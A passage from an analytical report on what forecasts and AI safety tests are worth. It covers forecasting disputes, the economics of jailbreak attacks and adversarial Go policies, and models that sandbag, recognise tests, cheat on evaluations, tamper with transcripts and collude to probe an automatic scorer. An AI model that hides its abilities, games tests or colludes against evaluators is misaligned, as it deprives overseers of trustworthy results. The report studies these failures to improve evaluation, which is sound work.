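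The later survey was about the laboratory trial of novices described in the previous section. The median forecaster expected 27% of participants with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The superforecasters' median was 16% and the virologists' was 40%. These forecasts overestimated AI's practical help, whereas forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their outbreak forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would change a decision only for someone whose threshold for acting lies between those figures. The forecasts also moved closer together, but the participants had seen each other's answers as well as the results.

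A repeat of the trial might matter more. If it found a fivefold benefit from AI, with 25% of the AI group succeeding, the median outbreak forecast would rise to 0.7%. But the forecasters' median prediction for a repeat in 2026 was that only 7% of the AI group would succeed.

Suppose the chance of a fivefold result is only 5%, and a government could eliminate the outbreak risk for 0.5% of the loss an outbreak would cause. It would buy the protection only after that result. With 100,000 deaths valued at $12 million each, the loss is $1.2 trillion, so the chance to learn of such a result would be worth about $120 million.

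### Has forecasting improved any decisions?

These calculations show what forecasts could be worth, but critics doubt that decision-makers get any of that value. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the post mentioned earlier, appeared on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He says he cannot point to a forecast that demonstrably improved an important decision. Charities that distribute malaria nets or campaign against cages for hens, by contrast, can count their results.

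The institute's chief executive replied in the comments that its work has informed AI companies' safety policies, US national security officials and government research. Most of the details are confidential. The chief executive also argued that the fair comparison is with think tanks and organisations that publish data, such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are similarly spread out.

Outsiders cannot give much weight to confidential successes described by the chief executive of the organisation that claims them. The comparison with think tanks explains why the benefits are hard to measure but doesn't show that they exist, and the chief executive admits to being disappointed by most evaluations of think tanks. The reply also lists citations in major reports and newspapers, which show that people read the forecasts.

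In one public example, forecasting research may have influenced a funding decision. Forecasters in an earlier tournament predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. According to the chief executive, these findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving, a large funder, to pay for better benchmarks, and the funder's announcement cites the tournament. Nobody has shown that the new benchmarks improved any later decision, or that the funder would not have paid for them without the tournament.

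Payment for forecasts is better evidence of their value than citation. The Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters, corrected the post's claim that it had received millions in funding, and said that most of its income came from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. Another commenter says that AI companies pay the institute for forecasts about safety. Clients may buy forecasts for other reasons, such as to appear careful, but they presumably expect some benefit.

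The critic's evidence is also limited. He has shown that public successes are scarce, but they would be scarce if forecasting were useless or if its users kept quiet. Very few successes might be enough to make forecasting worthwhile. Suppose the biological safeguards cost $3 billion a year and provide $10 billion a year in benefits. A forecast that led governments to adopt them six days earlier would be worth over $100 million. Supporters are therefore willing to wait for rare, large gains, but the same argument could justify almost any research on catastrophic risks. They need to show at least one case in which a forecast led to an earlier decision.

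A researcher in the discussion is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could provide much better evidence. They already use forecasts to decide how large experiments should be. Funders have become more cautious. Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund, which gave $15.9 million in 2025, has closed, although the critic expects the organisation to keep making some forecasting grants.

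### Small errors and large disagreements

Some practitioners think the critics and the funders pay too much attention to accuracy. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, who says he is a superforecaster, knows of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. He says most of the people he interviewed about one grant saw accurate forecasts almost as a by-product and valued the process more, because it produces useful questions and reveals disagreements.

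The cost-loss model supports part of this view. If the possible loss is 100 and decision-makers' thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 1, correcting a forecast of 63% when the true probability is 65% saves them 0.02 on average. If two officials discover in a meeting that one has been assuming a 20% chance and the other 60%, and the second is right, correcting the first saves 8 on average. This is 400 times as much, because the saving is proportional to the square of the error.

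But the officials get that benefit only if they work out who is right. In the adversarial collaboration, participants spent eight weeks setting out their disagreements in detail and could summarise each other's arguments well, yet their forecasts barely converged. Exposing a disagreement is most useful when one side has a fact that the other lacks, and less useful when the two sides differ about how much to trust long theoretical arguments, as these groups did.

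Small differences also matter at low probabilities. The four estimates in the biological study lie within 1.2 percentage points of each other, but the highest is five times the lowest. An official who ignored gaps of two points would treat them as the same.

### Which decisions depend on when advanced AI arrives

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level have more influence than most others. As examples, the institute's chief executive mentions people who choose careers because of these forecasts, and the scenario *AI 2027*, which popular videos have spread. The forecasts also differ widely. Some researchers expect "superhuman coders" by 2029. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that its expert panel gave a median 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive this century and, assuming it does,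 a median date of 2050.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The panel's milestone requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than writing software, so someone could accept both dates. A bank planning its defences against hacking should care more about the software date, and a government planning for unemployment should care more about the panel's date.

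The table shows what a disagreement of this size would mean if both dates referred to the same milestone. It assumes that the chance of reaching the milestone is the same in every year from the end of 2026. The early forecast gives a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and the late one gives a 40% chance by the end of 2050, half of the panel's 80%.

| Chance of reaching the milestone within | Early forecast | Late forecast |
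|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 2% |
| 3 years | 50% | 6% |
| 5 years | 69% | 10% |
| 10 years | 90% | 19% |

Suppose a precaution lasts three years and would prevent a loss if AI reached the milestone in that time. If it costs 5% of that loss, it is worth taking under either forecast. Requiring developers to report serious incidents or DNA suppliers to screen orders might be that cheap, in which case a government considering them would have little reason to pay for a more accurate forecast of the date. If the precaution costs 30% of the loss, only the early forecast justifies it, even if it lasts ten years. Halting a major line of research or spending a charity's whole endowment by 2030 could be decisions of this kind.

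Personal decisions can be just as sensitive to these forecasts. A student who wants to work on AI safety might first spend five years on a doctorate. The chance that AI reaches the milestone before she finishes is 69% under one forecast and 10% under the other.

Waiting to see whether AI reaches the milestone has limited value. Someone who starts by giving the two forecasts equal weight should still give the early one about 35% if AI has not reached the milestone by the end of 2029. If AI has reached it by then, that weight rises to 89%, but it is too late to prepare. Evidence about intermediate steps is more useful if the two sides disagree about those steps and the results arrive in time to act on.

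Even if people agreed on when AI will surpass human performance, much of the argument about risk would remain unsettled. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A policymaker deciding how strictly to control such systems would need to know what happens after they arrive, and could not learn that from a more accurate arrival date.

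## Attackers who search for the inputs a system handles badly

People who want to misuse an AI system look for requests that get past its safeguards, so their attempts depend on where those safeguards are weak. An average error rate predicts losses only if the inputs a system receives don't depend on which ones it handles badly. The date on which advanced AI arrives, by contrast, does not depend on where forecasters are weak.

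The expected loss per input is:

Σₓ P(x) · e(x) · L(x)

P(x) is how often input *x* arrives, e(x) is the chance that the system handles it wrongly, and L(x) is the loss if it does. In weather forecasting, P(x) does not depend on the forecaster's errors, so last winter's errors are a fair guide to next winter's losses. An attacker who finds a request the system handles wrongly can change P(x) by sending only that request, even if it would be a tiny share of ordinary traffic.

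### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a safeguard fails on one in 10,000 harmful requests. By the earlier formula for runs without a failure, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer cuts the failure rate to one in 100,000, that chance falls to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if the attacker makes 100,000 tries.

Real tries are rarely independent. An attacker will do worse than the formula predicts if they keep sending near-copies of a refused request, and better if they learn from each refusal.

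The tenfold improvement is worth more when tries are expensive. At 10 cents a try, the first success costs an average of $1,000 before the improvement and $10,000 after it. The improvement therefore stops an attacker who would pay up to $5,000. It makes no difference to one who would pay $50,000, or to one who would pay only $500 and would never have started.

If the attacker has only 100 tries, however, his chance of success is about 1% before the improvement and 0.1% after it, so it is again nearly proportional to the error rate. Detection also limits tries. If each failed try has a 1% chance of getting his account banned, the attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding before the ban. But if he can open new accounts for $20 each, he needs about 100 of them, so the bans add about $2,000 to his costs but no longer limit his tries.

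Sharing helps attackers much more than persistence does. If 1,000 people make ten tries each and don't share what they find, on average one of them succeeds. If they do share, the chance that somebody finds a failure is still 63%, but all 1,000 can then use it. The expected number of successful attackers rises from one to 632, unless the developer fixes the failure before the others learn of it.

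### Fixing most of the weaknesses

The earlier examples of diminishing returns assumed that nobody was searching for the remaining errors. Suppose a safeguard has ten weaknesses, and ordinary users trigger each by accident, at an expected loss of 1 per weakness. A single attacker is also searching for them, has a 50% chance of finding each one, and needs only one to cause a loss of 100.

| Weaknesses left | Expected loss from accidents | Expected loss from the attacker |
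|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 75 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the first five of the ten weaknesses halves the average error rate and the accidental losses, but the attacker moves to the other five, so the expected damage from attacks falls by only 3%. Fixing the last weakness prevents an accidental loss of 1 and a deliberate loss of 50. A developer that looked only at average errors would overrate the early fixes and stop before the most valuable one. In practice, the developer can seldom tell which weakness is the last, and if there are others it doesn't know about, fixing the last one it knows of will prevent less than the full deliberate loss of 50.

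### What a superhuman Go program missed

The board game Go offers a clean test of how well average skill protects against a determined opponent. KataGo, a program anyone can download, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took.

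The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that plays well above the level of the best humans. The attacking program still loses to amateurs, because it wins by drawing KataGo into a blunder that a person would avoid. Searching more positions helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

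Although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness. Ordinary games had shown KataGo's average strength but had not exposed the flaw.

Wang and colleagues also found a new weakness after fixing the first one. Their first attacking program, trained with only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It lost all 1,000 games against a version protected by a simple added rule. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version, which became the program that won 97.3% of its games.

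One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the problem to its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. But after about 50% more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo.

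*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own programme of extra training. The original attacker won no games against the resulting version, but training the attacker further, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type. When the defending program searched about 65,000 positions per move, newly trained attackers won 56%, 42% and 78% of games against the three defences, respectively.

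The defences still made the program somewhat harder to beat. After the nine rounds, the final attacker had used 26% as much compute as the program it was attacking, up from 14% in the earlier study, and it won less often. Another attacker, trained with under 5% of the program's compute, won 81% of games at a low search setting but 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little compute, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much compute as the defence itself.

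Both studies gave the attacker unlimited use of an unchanging copy of the program. The results therefore apply most directly to AI models whose weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit attempts, ban accounts and change its safeguards during an attack. But the Go results are a good reason not to judge any safeguard only by how well it stops past attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against known ways around its safeguards and also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

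### Measuring safeguards by the attacker's effort

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. It looks for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found one for every system it had tested. A test that recorded only whether the safeguards could be broken would have given every system the same result.

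The time each attack took was more informative. An expert needed ten minutes to break the biological safeguards of one leading system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break those of another released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the second one. But requests outside biology were often much easier to get through.

The two times aren't directly comparable, because the expert used an already public weakness in the ten-minute case but had to develop a new attack in the seven-hour case. Once somebody publishes the new attack, the next person may need only minutes. A comparison of two systems is also weak evidence of a trend. In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI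 from checking the final version.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the attacker's cost in dollars. It multiplied the price of one attempt by the number of attempts needed to check each candidate attack, and by the number of candidates an attacker would try before finding one that works. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemistry or hacking.

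The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known components and had an expert design another 500. They tried all 1,500 on four leading models.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert attacks that were universal | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
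| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A failure rate measured on random attacks greatly understated how effectively an expert could attack the first two models. The cost of an attack also depends on how the attacker tests candidates. Trying each candidate on eight requests first, and running the full check only on the promising ones, would cost between a fifth and a tenth as much as running the full check on everything.

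The $14,200 figure is a statistical bound. By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 1,000 random attacks could still have an attack success rate of up to 0.3%. The bound covers only this kind of search, and the study left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The security company Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular jailbreaks, so the released model may have been harder to break, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

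FAR.AI, the non-profit that ran the study, notes in its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. A person who gets detailed instructions for $58 may still fail in the laboratory, as most of the novices in the virus trial did.

### What a higher price is worth

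In the release example, safeguards always prevented the loss. Suppose instead that they only make misuse more expensive. The model still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, but the loss of 100 now occurs only if it is dangerous and some attacker is willing to pay the cost of breaking the safeguards. The chances in the second column are invented.

| Cost of breaking the safeguards | Chance that someone will pay it | Expected loss |
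|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 10 |
| $100 | 90% | 9 |
| $1,000 | 60% | 6 |
| $10,000 | 20% | 2 |
| $100,000 | 5% | 0.5 |

Raising the cost of breaking the safeguards from $1,000 to $10,000 reduces the expected loss by 4. This is a larger reduction than from the tenfold increase before or after it, because the largest group of attackers has a budget in that range. Safeguards that cost the developer 5 are worth buying if they cost $10,000 to break, since they then prevent an expected loss of 8, but not if they cost $1,000 to break, since they then prevent only 4. A developer that thinks the two figures equally likely should buy the safeguards, but would gain an average of 0.5 from a test that showed which figure was right.

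This assumes that the attacker can't switch to another model. If a rival offers an equally dangerous model that costs $100 to break, he will use that one. The expected loss is then 9 however strong the developer's safeguards are, so they can save at most 1. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers may switch to models that are easier to break, and the hundredfold difference in their results suggests that this could save attackers money. A regulator would then gain more from strengthening the safeguards on the weakest model than on the strongest.

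The attacker's costs can also fall while the safeguards stay the same. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported a test in which AI models tried to take over a well-protected simulated company network. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These prices are weak evidence of what attacks on real companies would cost, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. But if the cost of attempts in general fell by the same proportion, a defender would have to cut the share of attempts that succeed by about 60% to keep the attacker's expected cost per success the same.

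### Where average accuracy still matters

Much of the harm from AI systems is accidental. For example, OpenAI's simulation underestimated how often ChatGPT would use its web browser as a calculator, which nobody was trying to make it do. A developer that halves the rate of such a failure also halves the harm, and the usual reasoning about diminishing returns applies.

Average accuracy also matters when attackers give up easily. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts related to hacking, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each try were an independent draw from that set, someone who gave up after five tries would succeed 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with Sol. Someone who made up to 50 tries would almost certainly succeed with either.

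Those figures make the models look much less protected than they are in practice, because a model's own refusals are only one layer of its protection. Sol refused far fewer of these attempts than Astra did, yet it was one of the two models that Timm and colleagues could not break. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to catch harmful exchanges, looks for misuse afterwards, and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

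When a system has several layers of defense, even a mediocre layer can greatly increase the number of tries an attacker needs. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three, so the attacker needs about 1,000 tries instead of the ten needed against a single layer. Cutting one layer's misses from 10% to 5% doubles that to 2,000. If the attacker can defeat the layers one at a time, each takes about ten tries, for a total of about 30. If all three layers miss the same attacks, the second and third add nothing.

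Safeguards that will eventually fail can still be valuable if they fail late enough. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it. It estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to eight months. Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, so even perfect protection of closed models may keep a capability from attackers for only that long. If misuse would cause a loss of 10 a month, the delay is worth 40 to 80. It is worth more if defenders use the time to repair their software or prepare in other ways, because this also reduces losses after the delay.

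## Tests whose results the tested party can influence

An AI system, or the company that built it, may be able to influence the results of tests run before release. For example, a model might deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. If a model sandbags a test for dangerous abilities, the developer may release it without safeguards that it needs.

Suppose half of the dangerous models in the release example hide their ability so well that the test never flags them. The test still catches 90% of the others, so its overall sensitivity falls to 45%. A model that gets a clear result now has a 6.4% chance of being dangerous, above the 5% threshold for adding safeguards. A developer that knows about the hiding adds safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value to it. If the developer doesn't know, it trusts the clear results, and its total expected loss is about 6.2, or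 1.2 more than if it had never run the test.

| Dangerous models that hide | Sensitivity | Danger after a clear result | Value if the developer knows | Value if it assumes nobody hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.2% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 72% | 3.3% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 36% | 58% | 5.0% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 50% | 45% | 6.4% | 0 | −1.2 |
| 80% | 18% | 9.2% | 0 | −3.7 |

The test breaks even when about 36% of dangerous models hide. Below that share, the developer should act on the results. A developer that thinks no hiding and 50% hiding are equally likely should also use the test, which is then worth about 0.96 on average. Finding out which is true would be worth another 0.59, because the developer could ignore the test if half the dangerous models hide.

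Failed elicitation lowers a test's sensitivity in much the same way as a model hiding its capabilities. But hiding may become more common when somebody will act on the result, while testers' mistakes don't. A second test also helps less against hiding, since a model that hides from one test will probably hide from another like it.

### Why it can pay to react less

Banks lend according to credit scores, so borrowers have reason to raise their scores without becoming more reliable. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model how a decision-maker should respond. Their model fits a regulator that decides how much freedom to give each AI developer according to a safety score. A developer's true safety is η, and its skill at gaming the test is γ. If the regulator gives the score a weight of β, the developer's score is:

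x = η + mβγ

The number *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The regulator sets each developer's freedom at βx plus a constant, and its loss is the squared gap between that freedom and the developer's true safety. If *m* is 1, and safety and gaming skill are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the average loss is:

(1 − β)² + β⁴

Part of the loss comes from reacting too little to real differences in safety, and the rest comes from reacting to differences in how much the tested parties gamed the test.

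| How the regulator chooses the weight | Weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody games it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps revising the weight until it fits the scores it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A regulator that assumes nobody games the score does no better than one that ignores the score. Reducing the weight on the score from 0.68 to 0.59 helps because developers then game the test less. The regulator then relies on the scores slightly less than it should, but this adds very little error because the weight is still close to the best fit.

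The regulator must be able to keep its commitment to a weight of 0.59. Once developers have responded to that weight, the new scores are informative enough to justify a weight of 0.74. If developers expect the regulator to raise the weight, they will game the test more from the start. Competition makes such a commitment harder to keep. For example, a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses business to banks that don't.

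In this example, commitment reduces the loss by only about 9%, and most of the improvement comes from taking gaming into account at all. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can matter far more when the people with the lowest true quality are the best at gaming. The least safe developers might well be the most willing to game a safety test. But if all developers inflated their scores by the same amount, the regulator could subtract the inflation. The result can also reverse if the regulator cares enough about gaming skill itself, for instance because being good at deceiving testers makes a model dangerous.

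### The conflict with tight coupling

Earlier, the value of a test rose in proportion to how often its user acted on the results. This no longer holds if people distort results more when more depends on them. Suppose a regulator faces the costs in the release example, acts on a randomly chosen share of its test results, and requires safeguards in all other cases. When the regulator acts on a larger share of results, companies hide the danger of more models. The share of dangerous models whose danger they hide is half the share of results the regulator acts on.

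| Results acted on | Dangerous models that hide | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.51 |
| 36% | 18% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 37.5% | −0.08 |
| 100% | 50% | −1.2 |

The regulator does best by acting on about a third of the results. If it can't commit to that limit, it will be tempted to act on more, because each additional result is worth acting on as long as fewer than 36% of dangerous models hide. The share that hide reaches 36% when the regulator acts on 73% of results, and the test is then worth nothing.

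The strength of the companies' response is an invented figure, and a weaker response would justify acting on more results. Loosening the link also has a drawback that the table omits. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that people get used to ignoring alarming results when those results repeatedly have no effect on releases. A regulator can limit this by announcing in advance that it will require some safeguards at random, which is different from overlooking an inconvenient result.

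### When faking a result has a price

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study how to design a test when the tested party can falsify its inputs. Their main example is car emissions testing, where some manufacturers installed software that made cars pollute less during official tests than on the road.

Suppose approval is worth 100 to a manufacturer, and making a car appear one unit cleaner costs 50. The regulator can set the pass mark two units above the standard it wants. A car half a unit above the wanted standard then needs 1.5 units of faking, which costs 75, so the manufacturer fakes the result and gets approval. A car half a unit below the standard would need faking that costs 125, so the manufacturer gives up. The regulator approves exactly the cars it wants, although some of their manufacturers cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive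 falsification".

The test works less well if faking is cheaper. Suppose faking each unit costs 20 and the scale ends four units above the true standard. Even if the regulator sets the pass mark at the top of the scale, a manufacturer whose car falls just short of the standard can fake a pass for about 80. To deter this, the regulator has to approve such cars about 20% of the time when their manufacturers don't cheat. Faking then raises the chance of approval by only 80 percentage points, and that increase is worth no more than the cost of faking. If faking is cheaper still, the regulator also has to reject some good cars.

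If faking results takes no effort and carries no penalty, a regulator can get useful information only by detecting the faking. The regulator can then give less credit to results that show signs of falsification, which helps most when faking is easy and carries little penalty. In an earlier version of *Test Design Under Falsification*, Perez and Skreta found that, under its assumptions, the best test gives the decision-maker at least half the value of full information.

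A company that tunes a model to a safety test pays for the work and risks fines and damage to its reputation, whereas a model that already recognises tests may be able to behave differently during them with almost no effort or risk. A stricter pass mark therefore works better against gaming by companies than against hiding by models, which calls for better detection.

Forecasters can also game tests of their skill. An uninformed forecaster can pass some tests by strategically randomising their predictions. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass, but that an uninformed forecaster can fail despite randomising.

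### When the tested party wants an honest test

A test can also benefit the party that takes it. Suppose a hospital would gain 40 from a carefully built AI system and lose 60 from a carelessly built one. The supplier earns 20 from a sale if it builds carefully and 30 if it builds carelessly. If the hospital can't tell the two apart, it expects a carelessly built system and doesn't buy, so both sides get nothing. If the hospital commits to paying 2 for a perfect test and buying only if the system passes, the supplier builds carefully. The hospital then gains 38 and the supplier earns 20.

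The hospital has to commit to running the test. Otherwise, once it expects a careful system, it will be tempted to skip the test and save the 2, and the supplier will be tempted to take less care. In this case the supplier is careful because the hospital's decision depends so closely on the result.

The conflict returns if the supplier can disguise a careless system. A disguised system still earns 30, so the supplier will prefer it if the disguise costs less than 10. Tight coupling rewards careful work only if the disguise costs more than that. The choice between tight and loose coupling therefore depends on whether the tested party can fake meeting the standard for less than it would cost to meet it.

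If AI models pursue aims of their own, they may also have reason to influence their test results. A model would have reason to show its full ability if a good result led to something it sought, but not in a test for dangerous abilities, where a high score can only bring restrictions. Test results can also mislead when a model has no stable aims or any plan. If a developer keeps revising a model until it passes, the process favours versions that do well on the test, whether or not they are safe elsewhere.

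### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in a test only if something distinguishes the test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. It gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two kinds apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

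If the models' ratings follow bell curves of equal width, and a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, these scores correspond to recognising about 69% to 81% of tests, well above the 36% at which the developer's test becomes worthless. If every dangerous model hid its ability whenever it recognised a test, the developer could not rely on a clear result.

But the study asked models directly whether they were looking at a test. It did not measure how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether they then act differently. A model that suspects a test might underperform on purpose, cheat, behave unusually well, or misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. These responses would distort results in different directions, so a developer cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to every score.

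Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. They gave 35 models with public weights the same 200 harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real.

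The models look safer when a grader is announced than they do with the original requests. But testers need to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, and on that comparison the models were slightly less safe when they expected a grader. This is evidence against the study's claim that models behave no more safely in real use than in tests. The averages also hide large differences between models. Either the test or the real-use framing reduced one model's compliance by 44 percentage points, and calling a situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

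Telling a model in a prompt whether it is being tested is also different from the model recognising a test itself, which may depend on superficial cues. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer showed which were tests, the best model scored 62% at identifying them, and several that had done well before were close to guessing. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give stronger evidence that awareness of being tested can change behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or removing signals linked to this awareness shifted safety-related behaviour.

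Testers cannot rely on a model's answers to show that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that separated tests from ordinary conversations in all six models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. In four of the six models, the internal signal correlated no better than a random signal with whether an answer mentioned a test, so it may not capture everything relevant to test awareness.

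A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a test useless, even without proof that this awareness changed the result. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test too often. Awareness can also grow during training. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%.

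### When a model cheats

Sandbagging makes a model look less capable, whereas cheating usually makes it look more capable. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. The time horizon estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

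| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at 40 hours, whether it had to add them would depend on how cheating was scored. Testing on more tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle how to score cheating. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success overstates its ability to do honest work. For someone worried about hacking, the ability to find such exploits may itself be the dangerous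 capability.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. Its conclusion therefore relied partly on information from the company whose model it was testing.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. In the release example, a drop in the number of dangerous models and an increase in hiding lead to almost the same flag rate. If the share of dangerous models falls from 10% to 5% and none hide, the test flags 14% of models. If the share stays at 10% and half of them hide, it flags 13.5%. But a cleared model has a 0.6% chance of being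 dangerous in the first case and a 6.4% chance in the second.

In the Hugging Face incident in July, agents went beyond the test to find out how it worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand the automatic scorer rather than to steal the answers.

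Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible by mistake. Faulty tasks can therefore encourage cheating as well as distort scores. The agents cheated even though they believed the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately, and they put much of their effort into making illegitimate answers look legitimate. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check.

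The models also tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A tester who looks for cheating in a transcript needs to know that the model could not have altered it. METR's account is limited because some activity was missing from its data and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Developers as tested parties

A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities can get a low score by stopping its efforts to raise the score early, even if the model does not underperform deliberately. In the earlier example, better tools greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, so an outsider who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer stopped too soon.

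Developers sometimes want high scores. Leicht points out that alarming results also advertise how capable a model is, and that developers can promote such results through the access they give evaluators and the findings they feature in their reports. A company may therefore gain from a high score that attracts customers, but lose from one that commits it to expensive safeguards or a pause.

Training on a test is harder to judge, because it may make a model safer. If a developer trains a model to refuse the requests in a known safety test, the model may learn to refuse similar requests elsewhere, or only those in the test. The Go program KataGo, for example, learned to resist one known attack but still lost to new ones. Testing the model on requests the developer has not seen can help show whether it has become safer.

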